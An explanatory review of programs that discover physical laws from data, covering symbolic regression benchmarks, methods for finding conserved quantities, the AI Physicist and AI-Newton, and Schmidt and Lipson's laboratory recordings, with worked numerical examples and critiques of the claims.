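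For Newton's law of gravitation, the programs had 30 simulated readings with 10% noise. Among the most accurate formulas of each length, the one closest to the true law in accuracy and length explained 90% of the variation in the force but left out the distance between the bodies. The formula chosen the same way for Kepler's third law fitted six planets almost perfectly, but it used a hyperbolic tangent, a function that levels off, so it would give all very distant planets nearly the same orbital period. The benchmark may have made these problems harder than necessary by standardizing every column (subtracting the average and dividing by the spread), which turns a simple power law into a longer formula.

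Programs from 2026 do much better on the older textbook equations. *InsightSR* (2026) uses a language model to guide the search. *EditSR* (2026) corrects a neural network's first guess through a series of edits, and its training data included noise. Irwin and colleagues' program looks for a differential equation that the output obeys, converts its coefficients into exact numbers, then solves it.

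| Program | Textbook equations recovered without noise | Result with noise |
|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman, as listed by Irwin and colleagues | 55.8% | 33.1% at 0.001, 0.7% at 0.1 |
| *EditSR* | Above 50% | Above 50% at every level tested |
| Irwin and colleagues | 74.1% | 0.9% at 0.001 |
| *InsightSR* | 95% | 79% at 0.001, on a looser test of predictive accuracy |

The highest score is the hardest to interpret, because the textbook equations have been public for years and a language model may simply remember them. Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that new programs could no longer be compared fairly once SRBench had published its evaluation data. Irwin and colleagues' program solved all 14 equations of motion without noise but none at a noise level of 0.001. They suggest that their way of integrating the data suits values known to many digits. *EditSR*'s result matters most for real measurements,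 since it confirms that many of these formulas can still be recovered at noise levels where older programs fail to find them. However, it scored lower on the equations of motion, as most methods did.

Scores also depend on how researchers choose the input values. The original textbook problems draw them uniformly from convenient ranges, a practice that *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) lists among the criticisms of SRBench. A later version uses ranges and distributions closer to those in real physics. On that version, according to figures cited in *MOSAIC-SR*, AI Feynman solved at most a third of the easy equations, 5% of the medium ones and 6% of the hard ones. It had recovered largely the same equations perfectly in its developers' own test. Benchmarks have since multiplied, and *SymbolicArena* (2026) tries to condense 664 tasks into 50 that still distinguish between programs.

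### Missing terms and growing searches

If the list of terms is wrong, the program usually returns a formula anyway. A pendulum's acceleration is proportional to the sine of its angle. If SINDy is given only powers of the angle, it will fit a combination of the angle and its cube, which works for moderate swings but fails for large ones. Evolutionary programs can have the same problem. Irwin and colleagues gave seven symbolic regression programs 1,101 noiseless points of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics that no finite combination of sines, exponentials and logarithms can express. Six of the formulas fitted the points to within 3.4%. All seven were off by 27% to 167% just beyond the data, within half the width of the range.

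Adding terms and operations enlarges the search. One ball on a line has two variables, x and v, and a SINDy list containing every product of up to three of them has 10 terms, including a constant and powers such as x³. Ten balls moving in three dimensions have 60 variables, and the same rule gives 39,711 terms. Least squares needs far more data to fit that many terms, and many of the columns are similar.

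The number of formula trees grows faster. With the four arithmetic operations and x, v or a constant at the end of each branch, there are 36 trees with one operation and about 1.2 billion with six, counting duplicates. For the ten balls, there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ trees with six operations, and a formula for ten interacting balls would need many more than six. Cranmer notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Evolutionary search does not try every tree, but Kahlmeyer and colleagues report that all known symbolic regression algorithms are worse at recovering more complex formulas.

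Even a perfectly accurate equation describes only the system that produced the data, so anyone who changes the spring has to run SINDy again. Brunton and colleagues extend the method to systems with adjustable parameters by treating each parameter as another variable. To use this extension for springs, however, someone would first have to measure the stiffness k and the mass m, and then add kx/m to the candidate terms.

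## Finding conserved quantities such as energy

A program can also search a recording for a conserved quantity without first finding the equation of motion. It looks for a formula whose value stays the same from one reading to the next, but trivial formulas also meet this requirement, such as the number 7 or sin² x + cos² x, which equals 1 whatever the recording contains. For the ball on the spring, v² + 4x² stays at 0.04, but its square also stays at 0.0016 and its square root at 0.2. A useful method has to reject the trivial formulas and count v² + 4x² and the formulas derived from it as one conserved quantity.

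Comparing trajectories exposes the trivial answers. If the ball starts from 20 centimetres instead of 10, v² + 4x² becomes 0.16, while 7 is still 7. (Schmidt and Lipson, whose work led to Eureqa, used a scoring rule based on rates of change instead, which a later section explains.)

Gradients can show whether a conserved quantity repeats one already found. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which it increases fastest. Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026), in *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*, count quantities as independent if their gradients are linearly independent at almost every state. In the plane of x and v, the gradient of v² + 4x² is (8x, 2v). The gradient of its square is the same vector multiplied by 2(v² + 4x²), so the two quantities are not independent. A conserved quantity does not change along the motion, so its gradient must be perpendicular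 to the motion. A system with d variables therefore has at most d − 1 independent conserved quantities. The limit is one for the spring and three for a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), which has two angles and two angular velocities.

### Counting from the shape of a trajectory

*AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2020) counts conserved quantities without looking for their formulas. The state of a mass on a spring is a point in the plane of position x and velocity v, but energy conservation keeps it on an ellipse. The ellipse has one dimension fewer than the plane, so there is one conserved quantity. A constant such as the number 7 is also conserved but does not confine the motion, and the square of the energy confines it to the same ellipse, so neither affects the count.

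To measure the dimension, the program rescales the data, which turns the ellipse into a circle. It then moves states off the circle by random amounts of typical size L and trains a neural network to move them back. The returned points spread along the circle but hardly at all across it. Each direction with almost no spread counts as one conserved quantity. L must be larger than the noise but small enough that the circle is nearly straight over that distance.

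Liu and Tegmark tested this on simulated trajectories of 1,000 to a million steps from five systems, and all five counts were correct:

| System | Independent conserved quantities |
|---|---|
| Ball on a spring | 1 |
| Planet orbiting a star | 3 |
| Double pendulum | 1 |
| Charged particle in a magnetic mirror | 1 |
| Three bodies attracting one another in a plane | 6 |

They then used AI Feynman to look for formulas. Any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved, so they narrowed the choice by requiring the formula to equal 1 on one trajectory and 2 on another. AI Feynman found 10 of 13 formulas. The failures included the energy of the three-body system and that of the double pendulum at large swings. In those cases, the program could detect that a conserved quantity existed but could not find its formula.

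There is little evidence on how well this works with noisy data. For the three-body problem, the program still found four of the six conserved quantities (the position and velocity of the centre of mass) when the noise had a standard deviation of up to about 0.01 in the simulation's units. Those four are linear, and a standard statistical method finds them before the neural network is used.

The count also describes the trajectory rather than the system. When Liu and Tegmark released a double pendulum with both arms at about 65 degrees, it kept repeating the same motion, so its state traced a closed curve in four dimensions. The program therefore counted three conserved quantities, although a double pendulum conserves only energy. Short recordings can mislead too. If gravity differs slightly from an inverse-square law, a planet's elliptical orbit slowly turns, but the orbit's orientation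 looks conserved until the planet has completed enough orbits.

Adriazola and colleagues investigated how the number of conserved quantities depends on the range of states covered. By a standard theorem, a system with d variables has d − 1 conserved quantities within any small enough region where it is not at rest. Their method trains one network after another to find conserved quantities. It divides each network's error by a measure of its independence from the earlier ones, so a network that repeats an earlier answer incurs a huge penalty. The stopping rule, given in *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025), is to add networks until the error on held-out data jumps.

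For the double pendulum, the method found three conserved quantities in a small region, but as the region grew it found two and then only energy. The method is less reliable for systems that almost have an extra conserved quantity. In some versions of the Hénon–Heiles system, a model with four variables, a second quantity seemed to be conserved throughout the tested region, although only energy is conserved globally. These tests used exact rates of change from known equations. *AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022), which also checks whether the quantities are independent, starts from known equations too. Neither result shows that a program could find conserved quantities from noisy recordings.

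### Training a network to give a constant

ConservNet, the subject of *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2021), is a neural network that takes in a state and returns one number. For each trajectory, its training minimizes

spread of F(s) + |1 − spread of F(s + ε)|

where s is a state, F(s) is the network's output, ε is a random disturbance and the spread is the standard deviation. The output should stay constant along the trajectory but vary when the disturbance moves the states off it. A network that always returns 7 has no spread in either case, so it scores 1. A suitably scaled energy scores 0, which is better. Ha and Jeong proved that a constant output can never minimize this expression.

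The researchers tested ConservNet on three invented formulas, a predator–prey model and a planet's orbit, using 2,000 data points for each. Its output had a correlation above 0.9 with the true conserved quantity, whether the points came from 2 groups or 100. For the planet, it found angular momentum. It found energy only after the researchers gave every trajectory the same angular momentum. With added noise, it did better than an earlier network trained to detect whether two states come from the same trajectory.

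Ha and Jeong also tested ConservNet on Schmidt and Lipson's recording of a real double pendulum. The recording has 818 readings of the angles and angular velocities over 8.18 seconds. They trained ConservNet on the first 6.54 seconds, and its output stayed nearly constant for the rest. Plots of the output resembled plots of the ideal energy, although the pendulum's energy was not strictly conserved because of friction.

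That is encouraging, but one trajectory cannot establish a conservation law. For the spring, the formula (v² + 4x² − 0.04)(1 + x²) is zero throughout the original recording and changes when a disturbance moves the state off that trajectory, so it would pass ConservNet's test. But when the ball is released from 20 centimetres, the formula equals 0.12(1 + x²), which varies as the ball moves. The held-out readings came from the same swing as the training data, so testing on them could not reveal this kind of error.

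*ConCerNet* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compares trajectories directly, using contrastive learning. Its loss divides the squared differences between outputs on the same trajectory by the squared differences between outputs on all trajectories. Shrinking every output towards a single constant such as 7 reduces both by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change. The method assumes that the trajectories start with different values of the conserved quantity.

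They trained it on 50 or 100 simulated trajectories per system, with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and measured how closely its output followed the true quantity. The measure, R², is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none:

| System | True quantity | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ball on a spring | Energy | 0.997 |
| Chemical reaction | Total mass | 0.999998 |
| Planet | Angular momentum | 0.994 |
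| Planet | Energy | 0.858 |
| Heat in a rod | Total heat | 0.9995 |

When Zhang and colleagues gave the network two outputs for the planet, the outputs were usually linear functions of each other. The method rejects trivial answers, but it does not ensure that the outputs are independent.

A second network then predicts the motion, and the program removes any part of the prediction that would change the learned quantity. For the spring, this reduced the average violation of energy conservation from 0.012 to 0.00014. With ten times as much noise, the violation still fell from 0.081 to 0.0013 for the spring, but only from 0.58 to 0.50 for the planet.

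### Networks with energy built in

Hamiltonian neural networks learn a single function H of position x and momentum p, then calculate the motion by changing x at the rate ∂H/∂p and p at the rate −∂H/∂x. H stays constant during this motion, whatever function the network has learned, because its rate of change is (∂H/∂x)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂x), which is zero. Lagrangian networks also derive the motion from one learned function, usually corresponding to kinetic minus potential energy. Both designs assume that an energy-like function exists and only estimate its form. Zhang and colleagues found that a Hamiltonian network estimated the energy slightly better than ConCerNet for the spring and much better for the planet. They could not apply it to the chemical reaction or the rod because these are not Hamiltonian systems. *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (2026) combines prediction and the search for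 conserved quantities in one training objective, but it also relies on Hamiltonian mechanics.

### A method meant to avoid false discoveries

Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, presents a method that should report nothing when nothing is conserved. It trains a network ten times from different starting points, keeps the most nearly constant result and looks for a formula that reproduces it. Ray chose additional search methods to suit each system, such as a list containing logarithms for the predator–prey model. A formula then has to pass two filters:

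- On held-out trajectories, its typical fluctuation must be below 1% of its average value.
- Its average must vary between trajectories at least ten times as much as its value fluctuates within one.

The spring example shows why both filters are necessary. The value of 1,000 + x fluctuates by less than 0.01%, so it passes the 1% limit. But its average stays close to 1,000 however far the ball swings, so it fails the other filter.

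Ray tested the method on nine simulated systems and reports that it accepted formulas for all four systems labelled as having a conservation law and for none of the other five. The clearest success among those five is the Lorenz system, where nothing is conserved. Some formulas for it fluctuated by only 0.05%, but the method rejected them because they barely differed between trajectories. When Ray turned off the filter that rejects such formulas, the method accepted a false law.

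Most of the other rejections are not evidence that the method can recognize when nothing is conserved:

| System labelled "no law" | What it conserves |
|---|---|
| Lorenz system | Nothing |
| Double pendulum | Energy |
| Restricted three-body problem | The Jacobi constant, an energy-like quantity, in the usual circular version |
| Burgers equation | The spatial average, which is zero on every trajectory tested |
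| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation | The spatial average, again always zero |

It is reasonable to reject an average that is always zero. But the simulated double pendulum has no friction, so its energy is conserved, and reporting no law means failing to find it. The network's best output for the pendulum still fluctuated by 6%.

The successes have problems too. For the spring, the method accepted a trigonometric formula instead of the energy. Ray had varied the stiffness and mass between trajectories, but the formula search used only position and momentum. Changing either the stiffness or the mass changes the shape of the ellipse a trajectory traces, so ellipses from different trajectories can cross. A continuous formula that is constant on every possible ellipse must have the same value on any two that cross, and therefore everywhere, so the accepted formula can only be approximately conserved.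 The same objection applies to the coupled springs and the predator–prey model. In the Hénon–Heiles system, where the parameters were fixed, the method recovered the exact energy from a list of polynomial terms.

Ray also reports that noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changed none of the decisions. This result is hard to interpret. That much noise in position and momentum would make the calculated energy of a spring with unit mass, stiffness and amplitude fluctuate by about 20%, so the true energy would fail the 1% limit if the held-out trajectories were noisy too.

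### When a learned energy does not control the motion

Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, a student course project at Yale, tested whether a learned energy can keep generated motion realistic. They simulated a projectile, a pendulum and a ball on a spring, each for one second at a time. They trained a network to change little between neighbouring readings while varying between trajectories. One version also received the true energy at the start of each trajectory as a label, and the effect was dramatic:

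| System | R² with energy labels | R² without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| Pendulum | 0.997 | 0.0006 |
| Ball on a spring | 0.996 | 0.0002 |

Bukowski and colleagues conclude that many quantities are conserved and that the labels are needed to pick out energy. This cannot fully explain the results for the pendulum and the spring, where every conserved quantity is a function of energy. The networks may not have learned a conserved quantity, because the readings were only 0.005 seconds apart and almost any smooth quantity changes little in that time. Even the position x of their spring changes so little that the average squared change between readings is 0.00025 times the average of x². AI-Newton, covered in the next section, finds energy without such labels by comparing many experiments.

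Their most accurate network also used energy labels, and its structure forced its output to be a function of velocity plus a function of position. Its R² was at least 0.9999 without noise and about 0.987 with 1% noise. A separate sparse regression recovered all three energy formulas exactly, but the researchers had given it the true energy as the target and the correct terms as candidates. They present this result as a check of the software, not a discovery.

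They then trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to produce the motion one step at a time. After each step, the program adjusted the state to bring its energy, as learned by their most accurate network, closer to its starting value. The generated trajectories stayed close to the true ones, with a mean squared error of 0.0003 to 0.006, but their energy fluctuated 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the original simulations.

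Those ratios make the errors look larger than they are, because the original simulations had almost no fluctuation. For the pendulum, the generated energy had a standard deviation of 0.023, while the starting conditions spanned an energy range of about 14. The researchers also ran each condition only once. Still, the energy drifted even though the learned energy function was nearly perfect, because the nudges were approximate corrections and errors accumulated from step to step.

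## AI-Newton: general laws from 46 simulated experiments

The programs described so far start from scratch with every system. To find Newton's second law, a program has to use results from one experiment in another.

### An earlier attempt

Wu and Tegmark (2019), in *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, presented a program, the AI Physicist, that stores what it learns in one simulated world and tries it in the next. Each two-dimensional "mystery world" has regions with different forces. In one, a ball moves through a spring-like force, a gravitational field and an electromagnetic field, and bounces off four walls. The program receives only the ball's successive positions, not the locations of the regions, and has to predict each position from the previous two.

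It trains several small neural networks at once and minimizes the harmonic mean of their errors at each point. If two networks have errors of 0.01 and 1, the harmonic mean is about 0.02. Halving the smaller error halves the mean, but halving the larger one reduces it by only 1%. Each network therefore improves mainly where it is already the best, and ends up specializing in a different part of the data.

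The program then simplifies what the networks have learned. In a region with gravity, one network had coefficients such as 1.99999999 and −0.99999994, which the program replaced with 2 and −1. The result, where xₙ is the nth position, was

xₙ₊₂ = 2xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + 0.010882

This is the central second difference again, and it means the acceleration is constant. The number 0.010882 is the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time step. Other regions gave the same formula with different numbers, so the program replaced the number with an adjustable parameter and stored the result as a "master theory" of gravity.

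The AI Physicist solved 92.5% of 40 worlds. A world counted as solved if the program recovered its whole numbers and fractions exactly and its other constants to within 0.0001. A version with no stored theories solved nearly as many, 90%, but learned more slowly. It needed 83 passes through the data to reach a mean squared error of 0.01, while the full program needed 15. On new worlds with only a tenth of the data, the full program's error was more than a thousand times smaller than the other version's. The AI Physicist did not exactly solve any world containing a double pendulum.

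Its mean squared errors of about 10⁻¹⁴ are possible only with practically noiseless data. The program could have separate master theories for gravity and springs, but it did not connect them through mass or force.

### What AI-Newton stores

AI-Newton, from Peking University, is an attempt to make that connection. Fang and colleagues gave it a library of experiments and a store for what it learns, which at first contains only coordinates and time. For each experiment, the program receives the objects involved, their geometry, the adjustable settings and a noisy series of coordinates. The data don't include velocity, mass or energy.

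The program records everything it learns as formulas in a formal language. It defines velocity, for instance, as "for every ball i, dx[i]/dt". The phrase "for every ball" lets the program use velocity in any experiment with a ball, not only the one where the concept arose.

A concept can also be a fixed property of an object, such as a ball's mass or a spring's stiffness, or a universal constant, such as the gravitational constant. To define a fixed property, the program has to record how to measure it as well as a formula, because a ball's mass, for example, does not appear in its coordinates.

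### One trial, step by step

AI-Newton works in cycles called trials. It begins a trial by choosing an experiment and a few concepts, which requires a compromise between options that have paid off before and options it has hardly tried. Its value function takes its inspiration from the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, a standard method for such choices. In a common form, UCB gives each option the score

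average reward + c√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of trials so far, n is the number that used this option, and c sets how much to favour neglected options. Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 trials. An experiment that it has tried 50 times with an average reward of 0.3 scores 0.60. One that it has tried 4 times with an average reward of 0.1 scores 1.17, so the program picks that one. AI-Newton combines its own version of this idea with a neural network that keeps learning during the run.

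A time limit on each trial keeps the program away from complicated experiments at first. When enough trials in a row have produced nothing new, the program raises the limit.

The program then searches for simple polynomial relations among the chosen concepts and uses a chi-square test to check whether a candidate is constant. This test takes each reading's deviation from the average, divides it by the expected random error, squares the result and adds up the squares. Take 101 readings of the ball on the spring, and suppose the random error in each calculated value is 0.001 m²/s². For a true constant, the total should be near 100 and will rarely exceed 130:

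| Candidate | Typical total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| v² + 4x² | 100 | Accepted |
| v² + 3.9x² | 113 | Usually accepted, though wrong |
| v² + 3x² | 1,360 | Rejected |

With 10,001 readings, the total would be about 11,250 for v² + 3.9x² and about 10,000 for a constant, so the test would reject v² + 3.9x². The test works only if the size of the errors is known.

Searching for laws from scratch is impractical for an experiment with many balls and springs, so AI-Newton can also start from a general law it already has. If a law holds in several experiments but fails in the current one, the program looks for a simple extra term that would make it hold there too. Fang and colleagues call this plausible reasoning, meaning a guess from partial evidence that may be wrong.

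The search produces many redundant laws. For example, if v² + 4x² is constant for a ball on a spring, differentiating gives 2va + 8xv = 0, or 2v(a + 4x) = 0. Since the ball is moving, a = −4x, so the program does not need to store this equation of motion separately. AI-Newton makes such reductions with the Rosenfeld–Gröbner algorithm. The algorithm comes from differential algebra, which treats equations containing derivatives much as ordinary algebra treats polynomials. AI-Newton also varies one part of an experiment at a time to determine what each constant depends on. In a = −4x, the 4 changes with the ball and the spring, but not with the starting position.

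At the end of the trial, the program stores what is left. A quantity that stays constant in one experiment may be useful elsewhere, so the program makes it a concept. If a specific law also holds in several other experiments, the program proposes it as a general law.

### Mass from the stretch of a spring

In the paper's main example of a new concept, the program hangs a ball from a spring and takes the spring's stretch as the ball's mass. In textbook terms, the ball rests where the spring's pull equals the ball's weight, so the stretch is mg/k, where m is the ball's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is the spring's stiffness. The program always uses the same spring, so g/k is constant and the stretch is proportional to the mass. This measures mass in metres, but the unit of mass is arbitrary.

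If the ball later appears in a collision, the program goes back to the hanging experiment to get its mass. Han (2025), in the university's account, *PKU Research Team Makes AI System that Autonomously Detects Scientific Laws*, writes that AI-Newton derived the mass using Newton's second law. But in the paper's example, mass comes before the second law, which contains it.

AI-Newton can also define mass by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring, because the squared angular frequency is k/m. For a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the two methods would give:

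| Mass (kg) | Stretch when hanging (m) | Squared angular frequency (1/s²) | Stretch × squared frequency (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 200 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 0.098 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 50 | 9.8 |

Physicists call the first kind gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on a ball, and the second inertial mass, which determines how much the ball resists acceleration. The last column is constant, so either mass can be calculated from the other. According to Fang and colleagues, the program can identify this equivalence and then keeps only one definition. This is a neat result, but it would be more impressive in a laboratory, where the equality of the two masses is an empirical fact. In simulated Newtonian mechanics, the equality is guaranteed because the equations use the same m for both.

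### From kinetic energy to total energy

Once AI-Newton has the concept of mass, it can find a single conservation formula for collisions between different pairs of balls. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball moving at 3 m/s hits a stationary 2-kilogram ball head-on. The light ball bounces back at 1 m/s and the heavy one moves off at 2 m/s. The sum of v² falls from 9 to 5, but the sum of mv² is 9 both before and after the collision. Without mass, a program could still find that v₁² + 2v₂² is constant for this pair, but it would need a different coefficient for pairs with a different mass ratio. AI-Newton stores the sum of mv² as a concept, kinetic energy, and proposes its conservation as a general law.

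The law fails as soon as a spring is involved. For a 1-kilogram ball on the spring from the earlier sections, mv² falls from 0.04 at the middle to zero at the turning points. The program looks for something to add and finds a term proportional to the square of the spring's stretch, which rises as mv² falls. It stores this term as a new concept, elastic potential energy. Gravity then requires two more terms. With the usual factors of one half, the pieces are:

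| Experiments | Part of the energy |
|---|---|
| Elastic collisions | ½mv² for every ball |
| Balls on springs | ½k(L − L₀)² for every spring, where L − L₀ is the stretch |
| Balls near the ground | mgz for every ball, where z is its height |
| Stars and planets | −Gm₁m₂/r for every pair, where r is the distance between them |

Each extension leaves the earlier results intact. For example, a collision without springs has no spring term, so the longer law gives the same answer there as the shorter one.

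A law that gains a term whenever it fails can be hard to refute, and it would be worthless if every experiment needed its own term. Redish raised the same objection about force. The best evidence that the program has found something general is that three kinds of potential energy are enough for the whole set of experiments, including systems with several balls and springs that were not used to define the terms.

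### How Newton's second law appears

The second law develops in the same way, but from acceleration. For a ball that a spring and the Earth's gravity both act on, the program's law in the x direction is

ma + (∇V_k)ₓ + (∇V_g)ₓ = 0

where V_k is the elastic energy and V_g the gravitational energy. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, so (∇V_k)ₓ is the rate at which the elastic energy changes as the ball moves in the x direction. For a ball on a horizontal spring V_k is ½kx², which changes at the rate kx, and the law becomes ma = −kx. For a falling ball, the same law in the vertical direction gives an acceleration of −g. The program has separate laws for x, y and z because it has no concept of a vector.

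Force therefore enters as the gradient of an energy that the program has already defined. But the law contains more information than energy conservation. Differentiating the total energy gives only one equation, however many balls there are, which isn't enough to determine every ball's acceleration in three directions. For example, a magnetic field bends the path of a charged ball without changing its energy.

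Fang and colleagues illustrate the use of the general law with a ball on an inclined plane, attached to a fixed point by a spring. The ball's equation of motion is a long expression containing the three numbers that give the plane's tilt, the ball's three coordinates, and the spring's length and stretch. Symbolic regression would have a hard time finding that formula from data. AI-Newton derives it from the short general law and the geometry of the plane.

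The derivation depends on an unusual gradient operator. On a 45-degree slope with no spring, a ball accelerates horizontally at g/2, or 4.9 m/s², because the plane pushes it sideways. The general law has no term for this push. The gravitational energy mgz depends only on height, so its ordinary gradient in the x direction is zero. The long equation is correct only if ∇ measures how the energy changes as the ball moves along the plane. The operator therefore accounts for the plane's push, and the program never has to discover it.

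### Ten runs on 46 experiments

The 46 experiments involve balls, springs and inclined planes, and some of the balls represent stars and planets. They range from a single ball in free motion to four balls and four springs rotating together, and include collisions, pendulum-like motion, projectiles and orbits. The forces come from springs, gravity near the ground, and gravity between distant bodies. Fang and colleagues generated the data by solving the equations of motion and adding Gaussian errors. Their main text does not give the size of these errors, which matters a great deal because the program obtains velocity and acceleration by differentiating coordinates.

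With a limit of 1,200 trials, a run produced about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average. The laws included energy conservation and Newton's second law, and Fang and colleagues report that together they explained all 46 experiments. Some results differed from the textbook by a factor of 2, but this is harmless because a program that defines kinetic energy as mv² instead of ½mv² also doubles every other energy and makes the same predictions.

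Fang and colleagues recorded when each important concept appeared in ten runs. Simple concepts such as mass came before complex ones such as energy, but the order and timing otherwise varied widely. Different runs could also reach the same concept through different experiments. Momentum, for instance, came from collisions or from the motion of celestial bodies. The program still found the important laws when the researchers removed some experiments at random, although the time it needed changed. The exceptions were the very simple experiments, such as a ball in uniform motion or a single ball on a spring, because everything else builds on them.

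These results are stronger evidence that a program can discover physical laws than a high score on a list of textbook formulas. AI-Newton had to define mass, measure it and find out where else it applied, whereas the programs that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a table were given the masses as columns.

### Without prior physical knowledge?

The paper's title claims that AI-Newton works "without Prior Physical Knowledge". The main support for this claim is that the system had to find concepts such as mass and energy for itself. Nobody marked its answers as right or wrong during a run, and because it is not a language model, it could not have memorized Newton's laws from a textbook.

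Its designers, however, knew those laws very well, and their choices made the laws much easier to find:

- The program knows which objects are balls, springs and planes. A rule that begins "for every ball" assumes that balls have something in common, which is half of the idea that mass belongs to the ball.
- It receives Cartesian coordinates, along with the tilt of each plane.
- Its search covers simple polynomial relations, and most of the energies in these experiments are simple polynomials in the right variables.
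- Its gradient operator expresses force as the slope of an energy and deals with inclined planes automatically.
- Many of its experiments isolate one effect. Perfectly elastic collisions show kinetic energy alone, and free fall shows gravity alone.

People also supplied the rules for reasoning. In slides for a January talk, co-author Xiang Li (2026) describes the plausible reasoning as pre-established general rules. One of these rules is that a quantity conserved in one experiment should become a concept. This rule suits mechanics well, because conserved quantities unite the subject, but a program without it might have stored other combinations of position and velocity.

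The result is still not trivial. Any such program must be given a language and some data, and human physicists did not start from nothing either. AI-Newton was not told the laws or the main concepts, but its operators and experiments suit Newtonian mechanics so well that "without prior physical knowledge" is too strong a description.

All 46 experiments obey Newtonian mechanics. *NewtonBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents, alters physical laws by changing operators and exponents, so that agents can't recall them from memory. AI-Newton has no memory of textbooks to rule out, but running it on altered laws would be one way to find out how much these design choices matter. For example, each ball could have independent inertial and gravitational masses, or a steady pull could produce a steady velocity instead of a steady acceleration. If AI-Newton found the laws of those worlds as readily as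 Newton's, the claim in the paper's title would be much more convincing.

### Who picks Newton's law out of fifty?

A run ends with about 50 general laws. People then recognize two or three of them as the famous ones, which is easy for anyone who has taken a physics course. In each trial, AI-Newton chooses an experiment, searches for laws, simplifies them and stores new concepts, but no step ranks the general laws by importance. If it produced 50 laws about an unfamiliar subject, a physicist would have to read all of them and might not know which one mattered.

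The number somewhat overstates the problem, because the program has no vectors and so Newton's second law and the conservation of momentum each take up three places on the list. The program could also use information it already has to do some of the ranking itself, by counting how many experiments each law covers or how many specific laws follow from it. By either measure, Newton's second law should rank well above a relation that holds in only three similar spring experiments. People would still have to supply the ranking rule, but they could write it down before seeing the results, which would be a fairer test than recognizing Newton's law afterwards.

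### No friction and no real instruments

The three forces in AI-Newton's experiments all conserve energy, but almost every real recording of motion includes friction or air drag, which do not. Suppose drag removes 1% of the energy of the ball on the spring in each oscillation. With 101 readings over one oscillation and the same random error of 0.001 m²/s² as before, v² + 4x² passes the chi-square test because the loss adds only about 1 to the total. If the same number of readings covers ten oscillations, the total rises to about 220 and the test rejects energy conservation.

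AI-Newton would look for a term to add to restore energy conservation, but no useful one exists. Drag eventually brings the ball to rest in the middle, however it starts. Any continuous function of position and velocity that stays constant along each path must therefore have the same value on every path, so it gives no information about the motion. Physicists account for the lost energy as heat, which the program does not measure. Newton's second law could still hold with an extra term proportional to velocity, but that term would not be the gradient of any energy, so it would not fit the pattern by which the program built the law.

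Instrument faults could do more damage here than in a program that studies one system, because each concept relies on earlier ones. Suppose the ruler in the hanging experiment reads every stretch 5 millimetres too long. The 1-kilogram and 2-kilogram balls in the table above would then appear to stretch the spring by 10.3 and 20.1 centimetres, and the second ball would appear to have 1.95 times the mass of the first. In the collision described earlier, mv² would seem to drop from 9 to 8.8, even though the collision data contain no error. If the velocities were precise enough, the program would reject the conservation of kinetic energy in collisions, where its chain of energies begins. Adding Gaussian errors to simulated coordinates does not test how the program handles such instrument faults.

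AI-Newton's developers don't present it as ready for such data. In slides from February 2026, Li (2026) says it can carry knowledge between problems "within certain area" and lists "limited expressive capability" and "high cost in mathematics" as weaknesses. According to a note on its design diagram, language-model agents will replace part of it "for real discovery". By April, Jian (2026), in *AI Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, was instead describing AI-Newton combined with such agents. Jian's slides put a tick beside AI tools that help solve specific scientific problems, but question marks after "general theories" and "scientific insights". According to Han, the team is also trying to extend the approach to quantum theory, and its leader, Yan-Qing Ma, thinks the work can help train future systems to find general laws in real-world data.

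## Laws recovered from real recordings of motion

Real recordings contain unplanned friction, gaps and instrument errors. Programs have still recovered laws from them, though with more human help than some published claims suggest. In the best-known cases, people chose the physical system and recorded it, and the program received only the finished data. This places the work below level 3 on King's scale of autonomy, where a program selects and runs its own experiments.

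### Energy laws from air tracks and pendulums

Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, recorded the motion of equipment found in undergraduate laboratories. They attached one car to two springs, then two cars to three springs, on a low-friction air track. They also recorded a pendulum and a double pendulum. Cameras followed infrared markers on the moving parts, and the researchers converted the markers' positions into displacements and angles.

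The recordings were short, with 870 readings for the single car and 1,520 for the double pendulum (Schmidt and Lipson 2009, *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*). The double pendulum data also had gaps where the upper arm hid the lower one from nearly all the cameras. The researchers smoothed the readings by fitting simple polynomials to neighbouring points, which also gave them the velocities and accelerations.

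Their evolutionary program could add, subtract, multiply and take sines and cosines. To stop it from returning trivial constants such as the number 7, they scored each formula by how well it predicted the ratio between two rates of change. For the ball on the spring, suppose the candidate is v² + 4x². If its value is constant, any small change in x must be offset by a change in v, so 8x·Δx + 2v·Δv = 0 and

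Δv/Δx = −4x/v

When x is 0.05 and v is −0.173, the candidate predicts a ratio of about 1.2. The recorded ratio, acceleration divided by velocity, is −0.2/−0.173, which is also about 1.2. The number 7 does not depend on x or v, so its predicted ratio is 0/0 and it fails the test.

Scoring by ratios also makes the method tolerant of slight friction. Drag that removes 1% of the ball's energy in each oscillation lowers v² + 4x² by almost 10% over ten oscillations. But it shifts each ratio by only about 0.003, compared with a typical size of 2.

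What the program found depended on which variables it received:

| Data supplied | Result |
|---|---|
| Positions only (pendulum) | The circle on which the pendulum moves |
| Positions and velocities | Energy laws |
| Positions, velocities and accelerations (single car and pendulum) | Equation of motion |

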